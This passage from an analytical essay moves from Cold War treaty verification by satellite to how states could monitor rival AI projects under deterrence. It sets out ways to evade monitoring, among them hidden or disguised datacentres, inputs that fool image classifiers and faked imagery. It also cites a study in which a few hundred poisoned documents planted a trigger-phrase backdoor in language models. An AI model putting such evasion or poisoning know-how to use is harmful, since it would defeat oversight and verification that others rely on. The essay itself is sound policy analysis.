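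The loss came at a bad time, because the Senate was about to consider SALT II. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to recover enough of the lost capability to verify the treaty. The administration asked Turkey for permission to fly U-2 listening missions in its airspace, but the Turkish government first wanted assurance that Moscow would not object. The United States eventually set up replacement posts in western China. *SALT II*, a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, examined the charge that the Soviet Union could evade the treaty's limits undetected and warned that mutual suspicion would destroy almost any agreement the parties could not verify.

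None of these losses involved interference as the treaties used the word. Buying a satellite's manual does not damage the satellite, although reading it helps a government judge what to cover and when. The Iranian posts closed because the government hosting them fell. The clause restrained only the other party to the treaty, but the monitoring system also depended on third countries and on thousands of American employees keeping its secrets.

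### Fires mistaken for lasers

In 1975 something appeared to be dazzling American satellites over the Soviet Union. American journalists wrote that the Soviet Union was "blinding" them, perhaps with lasers. If deliberate, this would have been the clearest breach of the non-interference clause that anyone had alleged.

American analysts concluded that the light came from several large fires along broken Soviet natural gas pipelines. They also found that the events had not affected the United States' ability to monitor the treaties. Washington therefore never raised the matter in the commission. Officials later told the press that the fires had caused the light.

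Sceptics had some reason to doubt the pipeline explanation, because it came from the government whose satellites were supposedly under attack, and that government was also trying to protect an arms control policy. But the Ford administration had made other complaints in the same year and had no obvious reason to excuse this one. The episode also shows why the treaties let the commission discuss "unintended interference", since a sudden excess of light on a sensor doesn't show whether anyone caused it deliberately.

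### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in mid-1983, when it was partly built. The United States then had to show from the outside what the unfinished building was for.

The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), which contains instructions to the delegation for the 1988 review of the ABM Treaty, sets out the American case. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Its antenna was tilted to watch the horizon, where missiles would first appear. It resembled radars that the Soviet Union itself had described as early-warning radars, and it filled a major gap in their coverage. It was poorly suited to tracking objects in space, the purpose the Soviet Union claimed for it, because satellites in medium-to-high orbits would seldom cross its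 field of view and it could not follow the launch or landing of spacecraft from the test ranges then in use. Most of these points concerned geometry, which NTM could measure. The instructions included no complaint that the Soviet Union had hidden the radar.

Moscow proposed several compromises. In 1985 it offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. In September 1987 it let American congressmen walk through the buildings, and the next month it halted the work. The Reagan administration wanted the buildings demolished and their foundations blown up. It also threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough under international law to let the other party suspend or end a treaty. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later Foreign Minister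 Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

The Geneva commission did little to get the radar dismantled. It had been active under Carter, but Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the first Reagan administration played it down and how public accusations of cheating made useful talks harder still. In 1985 Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that the commission had never resolved a significant compliance issue, which the history of the 1970s contradicts. In 1988 American delegates had instructions to avoid technical discussion of the violations and to say that a second session that year was unnecessary. The radar came down after Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev. American pressure had kept the subject open for six years, but nobody can say whether quieter diplomacy would have taken less time.

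### Why did both sides hold back?

The clause cannot have started the restraint, because the restraint is older. The clause may have helped to sustain it, though this is difficult to test. From October 1972 until New START expired in February 2026, at least one treaty protecting the two countries' satellites was always in force, so there is no long period without a clause to compare. Both governments also gave up little by making the promise. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) points out that an agreement resting on unilateral monitoring adds no new threat to a state's security, because satellites photograph its bases with or without a treaty. Both governments had already put up with this for nine years, so their later restraint is weak evidence that the promise influenced them.

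The separate rule on concealment offers better evidence of an effect, because governments changed what they were doing after a complaint based on the text. American crews are unlikely to have given up their shelters without such a complaint, since the shelters were useful and nobody in Washington thought them dishonest. But the same commission made no progress on encryption in the 1980s, when SALT II was unratified and relations between the two governments were very poor. The rules seem to have worked while both sides wanted the agreements to survive.

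Weak weapons explain the restraint of the early 1960s well, but later restraint less well. From 1968 the Soviet Union tested an interceptor that manoeuvred close to a satellite in low orbit and exploded. The United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific until the mid-1970s, though firing one would have endangered its own satellites too. Photographic satellites flew low enough to be in danger, while the American early-warning satellites, some 36,000 kilometres up, were out of reach. The treaties did not forbid developing such weapons. If only a lack of weapons had held the Soviet Union back, it should have attacked the low satellites after the tests, but the State Department reported in 1979 that it had not. The Soviet interceptor was slow and could not have destroyed many satellites quickly, so its limits may still have made an attack less tempting.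 They do not explain why neither side tried milder harassment, such as jamming.

Mutual dependence on satellites best fits the timing of the 1960s, but the two sides did not depend on them equally. Graybeal told the senators that Soviet officials who wanted to know what had happened to an old American missile silo could check the county records or drive out and walk up to it. Americans could not do this in Siberia. Buchheim added that Moscow would never admit to verifying a treaty by reading Time magazine and insisted on satellites anyway. Satellites therefore mattered less to the Soviet Union for checking treaties than for tracking American forces, and perhaps for being treated as an equal. Those were still reasons to avoid a contest in which the two sides shot at each other's satellites.

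An agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, signed in September 1971, eight months before the ABM Treaty, is direct evidence that both governments also feared what might follow a loss of early warning. It required each to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of war. That fear explains the safety of photographic satellites less directly, because they do not give warning of a missile launch. But a cautious rival would have known that a government that suddenly lost one might well wonder what was coming next.

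Dependence and fear of war therefore predict the same behaviour in peacetime, and the available evidence cannot distinguish between them. Internal Soviet papers might, if they recorded a proposal to blind an American satellite and the reasons for rejecting it. The declassified documents are mostly American, and they cover what Washington observed much more fully than the options Moscow rejected.

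## How well can one state see another's AI projects?

Satellites could monitor missile silos well because a silo stayed in one place and had one use. An analyst who had counted the silos knew much of what was needed to verify compliance with the Interim Agreement. A large AI datacentre also stays in one place and is, if anything, easier to photograph. But a datacentre used to pursue superintelligence can look the same from above as one that runs a streaming service.

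### What a state can observe without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes five methods as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It takes the term from arms control but widens it to cover anything a government can do without the other side's approval. Only remote sensing would clearly have counted in 1972, so a treaty that copied Article XII unchanged would leave most of the list unprotected. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI treaties, two of which add hacking and intercepted signals.

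| Source | What it can show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling equipment, rough power capacity | Underground or disguised sites |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is running | Pumping the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity use | Large, steady loads | Putting the datacentre inside a power plant |
| Customs and sales records | How many chips reached a country or buyer | Home-made or older chips |
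| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Shell companies |
| Intercepts and hacking | Plans, code, test results | Good security |
| Insiders | A project's purpose and progress | Secrecy and small teams |

Customs and financial evidence comes mostly from records that the watching state or its allies already hold, such as an exporter's paperwork. This kind of accounting can trace most frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips are truly unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is too high to be very reassuring, and the method weakens once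 a country makes its own chips, because those don't go through customs.

Electricity use is hard to monitor from abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest getting grid data through espionage or installing meters, then estimating computation from the energy used. Unlike most commercial buildings, a datacentre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, some as large as 500 megawatts. A datacentre with its own gas turbines might barely appear in the grid's records.

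According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a state acting alone can learn the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power. Even with all these methods, it cannot reliably learn in detail what the rival is computing.

### Measuring a datacentre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fullest published account of how to estimate a datacentre's size from outside, lists three features that together distinguish an AI datacentre from a warehouse: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment matters most because the chips turn their electricity into heat, which the owner has to remove.

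An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of several hundred cooling products, and the model converts these features into a cooling capacity for each unit. The power available to the computing equipment is then:

*computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for the heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

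Most estimates are less exact than that. The model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, although Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch expects an individual estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft datacentre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

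These errors are tolerable for deterrence, because a government worried about a gigawatt project doesn't need to know whether it is really 800 megawatts. Incomplete coverage is the bigger problem. Epoch estimates that its database held 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited only 15 percent from an earlier version, so the search is getting better. But these figures aren't detection rates, because Epoch gives priority to large sites and many of the companies it follows announce their datacentres in press releases.

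Open-source monitoring also works far better for American datacentres than for Chinese ones. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch's data, shows only three of its 86 sites in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Graybeal's remark that Soviet officials could check the county records still applies. An American datacentre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and local governments often post the application online, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name, where an analyst in Beijing can read it. Analysts in Washington will often find nothing comparable for a Chinese site, though *From Gigabytes to Gigatons* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) inventories Chinese datacentres by location to study their carbon emissions.

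Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a datacentre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through 2024 and 2025. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. Afterwards the outside changes little, and according to the study, ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to following operations or to finding a datacentre that isn't already known.

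Thermal images partly fill that gap. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's satellites, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, can show when a facility has gone from construction to operation. SatVu sells the images, so the claim needs independent testing, but it is physically plausible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect a working datacentre to stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously.

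### What can stay hidden

Nobody seems to have published a probability that an intelligence service would find a deliberately hidden AI datacentre. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest, by estimating the size at which each detection method stops working. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

By one estimate, the smallest datacentre that satellites can identify uses about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A datacentre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but takes up only about 2,000 square metres, and so much cooling equipment looks odd on such a small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A datacentre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled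 chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

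A site in that range could carry out training that some proposed treaties would ban. Four of the proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁵ in about two weeks. It would need four years to reach 10²⁷, but a site ten times larger would need only five months.

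Putting the site under the sea would not do much to hide it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 megawatts in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They think a thermal satellite would probably miss the cluster once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. But building it would be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and most can be tracked. It would also be hard to maintain. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions came about every three hours for 54 days, and many repairs to such clusters involve unplugging a part and cleaning it by hand.

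Teague and colleagues think a state evading a treaty would be more likely to use an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier datacentres are too large and hot to put underground easily. That is probably true of gigawatt campuses, but a rival that wanted to hide would presumably build something smaller and accept slower progress.

A state could also build several datacentres and train one model across them. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that a DeepMind method cut the bandwidth this requires by a factor of 100. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such training will soon be only slightly less efficient than training in a single datacentre.

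Better algorithms further shrink the projects that satellites must detect. According to an estimate RAND gives, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a project that needs 40 megawatts today would need 10 in sixteen months, which is the limit of what satellites can detect.

### Seeing the building and knowing what happens inside

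Monitors who have found a datacentre and measured it correctly may still not know who is using it. AI companies often rent capacity from cloud providers, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the probable user but marks this "speculative", even though the site is in the American Midwest and Google is not hiding it.

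Power also becomes a worse guide to computing capacity as chips improve. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 1.7 times as much power and 4.5 times as much computing capacity. An analyst who assumed the site still used the old chips would underestimate its capacity by more than half.

It is hardest to establish from outside how the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even distinguish an AI datacentre from another kind. MAIM requires a much finer distinction, since the same AI chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of automated researchers. Running the automated researchers would be the intelligence recursion, and it may look the same from orbit as the other uses.

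To learn what a rival's AI model is for, a government needs people or hacked computers inside the project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a capable state could try to break into the network, recruit employees at every level, and analyse the facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the work, all at the same time. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither datacentres nor laboratories were secure enough to stop a state from stealing a model outright. If so, a rival could presumably learn what the model was for.

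Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. He suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to monitor them. Weaker security would also make it easier to steal a company's models. The access it preserved would be less dependable than a satellite's repeated passes, because a software update can cut off a spy's access.

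### What AI adds to the analysis

AI helps most with the tedious part of this work. Finding an unknown datacentre means checking many other buildings, and software can rank them so that an analyst starts with the most likely. Datacentres are also built in a fairly regular order (cleared land, foundations, steel, roof, cooling units and a substation), and software can monitor thousands of sites for that sequence. Language models help with documents. Epoch uses AI tools to locate and search permit databases, which often gives a precise address when imagery has not.

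American intelligence agencies were slow to adopt such tools. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* described a 2021 warning by a group of experts that the agencies were well behind the technology. NGA's current use of computer vision suggests that they are no longer so far behind in imagery. Published error rates for the agencies' own systems are hard to find, so outsiders have to rely on open research to judge how well they work.

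The most relevant test was small. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify datacentres, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample. It missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

A perfect score on large datacentres is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag other buildings, which matters when the search is wide. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a hundred would produce 1,000 false leads from 100,000 factories and warehouses. If the country had five hidden datacentres and the program found them all, analysts would still have 200 false leads for every real one.

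The examples used to build such tools also limit them, because most are ordinary datacentres with visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design already lacks obvious external fans and can still house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. A state building in secret would have strong reason to depart from the usual design, and it could also try to deceive the software deliberately.

Combining sources should catch some of what each one misses. Epoch had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, for a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and settled on 147. An AI system could do similar cross-checking for every suspicious site in a country. The benefit depends on the sources failing for different reasons. If the rival has registered its datacentre as a cryptocurrency mine, then the satellite image, the power records and the company filings may all support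 the same wrong answer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is running a covert AI project. It has two detection methods, one that would detect a real project 60 percent of the time and another that would do so 50 percent of the time. Each also gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no project. The government treats a hit from either method as an alarm. If the methods err independently, both miss a real project 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so together they detect one 80 percent of the time. The combined false alarm rate also rises, to about 10 percent.

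If 1,000 governments were in this position, 50 would have a rival with a covert project. The monitors would detect 40 of those projects and raise false alarms about 95 of the 950 rivals without one. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability of a project from 5 percent to about 30 percent. Of the 865 cases with no alarm, ten would involve a missed project, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1.2 percent.

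A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit an innocent rival seven times out of ten, even with monitoring that most analysts would be glad to have. It would do better to check again, because a second alarm from an independent and equally reliable check would raise the probability that the rival is guilty to 77 percent. But frequent checks also produce more false alarms. With twelve independent checks a year, an innocent rival would set off at least one in about seven years out of ten.

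If interference cuts detection from 80 percent to 40 and leaves the false alarm rate unchanged, the monitors miss 30 of the 50 projects. With no alarm, the probability of a project is then about 3.4 percent, almost three times as high as before, and an alarm raises it only to about 17 percent. These figures assume that the government knows how much detection has fallen. If it doesn't, it will still put the probability of a project at 1.2 percent when there is no alarm.

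### Is this enough for deterrence?

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM requires more of intelligence services than they can deliver. He thinks it relies too heavily on chips, computing capacity and datacentres as signs of progress, when a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data could matter as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

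Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come and go before anyone confirmed it, and that the work might be scattered across many laboratories and sites. He expects American agencies to have the harder job, because Chinese laboratories are more difficult to infiltrate. Espionage may also provoke a crisis, since a spy needs much the same access to check on a rival's project as to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence brings such dangers. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice and disrupt it. The worked example partly supports this, because a few months would let a government recheck a doubtful alarm instead of acting on it. Delaney agrees that months or years would probably be enough for China to notice. He adds that China could watch closely and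 still misjudge, because many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the problem of hidden projects is weaker. They say that a rival which hardens its facilities and refuses all transparency will have given "ample confirmation" of its intentions. But a company that only wants to protect its models from thieves will also harden its facilities, and a government will refuse foreign inspectors for many reasons. Secrecy is some evidence of a dangerous project, though probably not enough to justify an attack. They argue more convincingly that verification could in time supplement espionage. Arnold had objected that the AI tools for this might arrive only after the dangerous threshold had been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that work on verification since *Superintelligence Strategy* looks promising, but this doesn't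 show that the tools will be ready in time.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, sets out three conditions for a workable red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI thinks fully automated AI research fails as a red line because it comes so late. The step from acceptable automation of software work to a decisive advantage could be very short. A laboratory could also approach the line gradually, handing slightly more of its research to AI each month, so that no single month's change justified an attack. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and foreign governments have less information than they do.

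*Refining MAIM* also argues that the plan to obtain inspections by threat is circular. A threat to punish a recursion means little unless the state making it can detect one, which is why it wanted inspections. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as any very large datacentre that refuses inspectors. But it would then be threatening many harmless datacentres, and MIRI expects states to resist this kind of blackmail.

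MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in datacentres. The evidence on detection supports this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They do not believe anyone could run a covert factory for frontier chips today. A state could monitor such a limit largely with satellites and trade records, without having to learn what a rival's researchers are doing. The limit would also delay AI that no rival has reason to fear, a drawback MIRI accepts.

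## What would count as interference with AI-enabled intelligence?

A limit on chips or large datacentres would be easier to monitor than a ban on automated research, but only if the rival did not interfere with the monitoring system. An AI-enabled system depends on the satellite, the radio link that sends its images down, the model that analyses them, the computers that run the model and, often, companies that sell the images or the model. A rival could damage the system at any of these points, and the 1972 non-interference wording protects the satellite much better than the rest.

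| What the rival does | Would a clause like that of 1972 cover it? | Would the victim notice? | Could the victim tell who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a satellite with a missile | Yes | At once | Usually |
| Jams its radio links | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Dazzles its camera with a laser | Yes | Often, but it may look like a fault | Sometimes |
| Disguises a site or builds decoys | Only through the ban on concealment | Perhaps never | Yes, once it noticed |
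| Breaks in and inserts false images | Probably | Perhaps not for a long time | With difficulty |
| Corrupts the analysis model | Arguably | Perhaps never | With difficulty |
| Disables the computers | Arguably, less so if a company owns them | At once | With difficulty |
| Gets a supplier to cut off images or a model | No | At once | Not always |

### From the satellite to the model

A non-interference clause would deal mostly with methods of attack that are hard to trace. Anti-satellite missiles are the easiest to trace. Swope, Bingen and colleagues (2024), in *Space Threat Assessment 2024*, note that a victim can identify the launch site. They rate jamming as only modestly attributable, and lasers and cyber operations as harder to trace. When they wrote, no country had destroyed or permanently disabled another's satellite with a missile, a laser or any similar weapon. Secure World Foundation's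 *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers 13 countries, found only non-destructive methods in use in active conflicts.

A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera temporarily or, if it is strong enough, ruin it. The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises the government on space, warns that the traces of such an attack can resemble a natural event or an ageing component, and that often only the satellite's operator can confirm that anything happened. In 1975, American analysts had to decide whether lasers or burning gas pipelines had dazzled their satellites.

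The US government has generally not said publicly who interfered with its satellites, even when it could. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020) explain that naming a culprit might reveal what American sensors can do and expose the United States to criticism from other countries. They contrast this with cybersecurity, where victims name attackers fairly freely. A government whose image-analysis software had been fooled would have even more reason to keep quiet, because to prove the interference it would have to show which images the software had misread, and the rival would learn which tricks work.

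It is uncertain whether the 1972 wording extends beyond the satellite to the computers that process its images. Gleason and Riesbeck think it could apply broadly. Because nobody had defined NTM, the United States and Russia came to treat the ban as covering each other's whole fleet of military and intelligence satellites. Gleason and Riesbeck suggest that even commercial communications satellites may qualify when they relay data from sensors that monitor the nuclear test ban. If a relay counts because it carries monitoring data, the case for counting a computer that interprets the data is at least as strong. But this argument relies on the treaties' purpose, and a rival could answer that the treaties meant only instruments that observe, which would exclude a rented server in Virginia.

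The analysis model is a file, which an attacker can alter without breaking any equipment. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in training data were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. The models otherwise behaved normally, which suggests that ordinary tests could miss a corrupted model if the testers don't know the trigger. But the experiment used a harmless fault and models much smaller than the best ones, so it doesn't show that anyone could blind an intelligence agency this way.

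Spying on the monitoring system is different from interfering with it. The 1972 clause did not forbid the Soviet Union to buy a satellite's manual, and by the same reading it would not forbid copying an analysis model, which leaves the original working. Altering the model would be interference, but both acts begin with the same break-in. Swope and colleagues point out that an intruder in a network can use the same foothold for espionage, disruption or destruction, and that the intruder's purpose is often unclear. A victim who finds the intruder early therefore has to guess whether the aim is to spy or to interfere.

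Legal protection is weakest when a state depends on a supplier. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that provides commercial satellite images. That was not interference in the 1972 sense, since neither side had promised to supply the other with anything. A state that relies on foreign images or a foreign AI model has no treaty claim if the supplier stops selling, even when a rival government has pressed the supplier to stop. It can avoid losing access to a model by running a downloaded copy on its own computers, but it then has to trust the download. Physical attack is also a concern, and CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* raises the question of whether governments will increasingly see commercial satellites as legitimate military targets.

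### Fooling the software

A rival can also leave the monitoring system untouched and change its inputs. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* collects experiments, up to 2021, in which researchers made image classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. Small changes to the pixels could make a classifier label a sloth as a racing car, and stickers on a street sign could make it mistake the sign for a different one. At a 2019 colloquium of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Hava Siegelmann suggested that an adversary might use the same approach to make a tank look like a delivery truck. She said people in the field found such attacks much easier to design than defences.

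Most of these results overstate the danger to satellite monitoring. An attacker needs access to the image file to change its pixels, but a state hiding a datacentre controls only the building. The state must also guess how its rival's model works, and its disguise has to work despite changes in angle, season and light. The street sign result is closer to this problem because the stickers were physical objects.

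Cruder methods may be enough, however. During the war in Ukraine, Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a photograph would still recognise the bomber, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

That is reassuring only if a person looks at the images. If software sorts them first, an analyst can correct its false alarms but may never see the images it wrongly filters out. The watching government will not know that its detection rate has fallen, so it will keep treating a lack of detections as reassuring, as in the invented example where a covert project was almost three times as likely as the government believed. Other sources help here, because painting a datacentre's roof does not hide its heat, and a state that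 releases the heat into a river still has to buy the chips.

The 1972 clause on interference doesn't cover a pattern that makes a classifier overlook a building, because the pattern doesn't touch the rival's equipment. The ban on deliberate concealment might cover it, although it is odd to call a building concealed when anyone can see it. The owner would struggle to claim an innocent purpose. A shelter over a missile silo keeps out the weather, but a pattern that serves only to confuse a classifier is fairly good evidence of intent. Decoys are harder to fit under the ban because they show the satellite something false instead of hiding something real, but they can still impede verification by using up analysts' time.

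Faked satellite images cause a similar drain. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes research in which AI produced images that matched a real place's landscape but added roads or buildings. Todd Myers of NGA said in 2019 that intelligence agencies could detect fakes made by the leading method of the time, but that detection was slow and costly and required extra images for comparison. Once fakes are circulating, analysts also have to check genuine images.

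A fake satellite image is most useful to a state that needs only a few days of confusion, for example while it moves troops. It would be less useful for hiding a datacentre that takes a year to build, since the watching state can photograph the site again. A forger would also find it hard to plant a fake in a government's own collection, because that would require breaking into the satellite link or the archive. The more likely target is a parliament or an ally that relies on published images. The government can then expose the fake only by releasing a better picture, which may reveal how good its satellites are.

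The watched state may also supply the false data. Under many arms control agreements, each side declares what it has, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* warns that analysts may train their software on those declarations. If a state described an unusual datacentre as a typical commercial one, the software could learn to treat that design as harmless. The false declaration would break any treaty duty to exchange accurate data. It would be hard to call it interference, even though it might damage the analysis more than a laser would.

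### When sabotage also blinds

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four developers of frontier AI models. How much intelligence analysis now depends on those models is not public. But if a government analysed its satellite images with a company's frontier model, or in the datacentre where the company was training its next one, an attack on the company's AI project would also damage the government's ability to watch its rivals.

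This is entanglement, and it would be especially awkward under MAIM, which needs sabotage as a threat and monitoring as a reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then physical strikes. The lower rungs are milder for the AI project but may be worse for monitoring. A government whose datacentre loses power knows that it can no longer analyse its images, but tampering could pass unnoticed from a laboratory's model into an intelligence agency's copy, which the agency would go on trusting. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because saboteurs can hide behind ordinary bad luck. The same uncertainty would make it hard for the victim to know what else had been damaged.

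James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has studied the nuclear version of this problem. Some of the American satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack also help in conventional war. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack these early-warning systems in a conventional war. Even limited strikes could leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear attack, and Washington might take them as preparation for one. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he calls these "incidental attacks", because the attacker is targeting the conventional function but also damages the nuclear one. Cyber operations are riskier still, since a target may mistake spying on a warning system for an attempt to disable it.

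The same thing could happen to satellites that watch AI projects. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* counts more than 510 Chinese satellites that can gather intelligence and notes that they help China find American aircraft carriers. In a war in the Pacific, the United States would have reason to blind them to protect its ships. China would also lose part of its view of American datacentres, and might wonder whether that was the aim.

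Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a covert AI project. The government runs its monitoring in a datacentre that also hosts a large AI project of its own. A rival with a covert project would have a 50 percent chance of attacking that datacentre. A rival without one would have a 10 percent chance of attacking it, out of fear of the AI work there. Among 1,000 such rivals, 25 of the 50 with covert projects would attack, and so would 95 of the other 950. After an attack, the government should therefore raise its estimate from 5 percent to 21 percent (25 out of 120). Nearly four-fifths of the attackers would have no covert project, but the government would have lost its best means of finding out whether its rival had one.

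The AI case looks less dangerous than the nuclear one in one respect. A government that loses its missile warning may think it has minutes to decide what to do. If a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a government that loses its analysis software has time to repair it, and human analysts can examine the most important sites in the meantime. The AI case looks more dangerous in another respect, because MAIM calls for sabotage in peacetime as its normal means of enforcement, whereas Acton's incidental attacks happen in a war that has already begun.

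Some analysts think the nuclear danger is exaggerated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have struck systems that could serve both nuclear and conventional purposes without starting a nuclear war. It adds that leaders may leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky, which it calls "deterrence through entanglement". That may help prevent nuclear war, but it would weaken MAIM, because a government could put its missile warning or satellite analysis in the same datacentre as a recursion to deter rivals from attacking it.

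The obvious remedy is to run monitoring on separate computers, with a separately stored copy of the model. A state can do this without anyone's agreement, and has a selfish reason to, since it protects its own intelligence. Software that detects cooling towers also needs far less computing power than a frontier training run. Cost may still be an obstacle, as it was with nuclear systems. According to Acton, efforts to save money after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups. Separation also helps reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a government may not want to reveal where its intelligence computers are.

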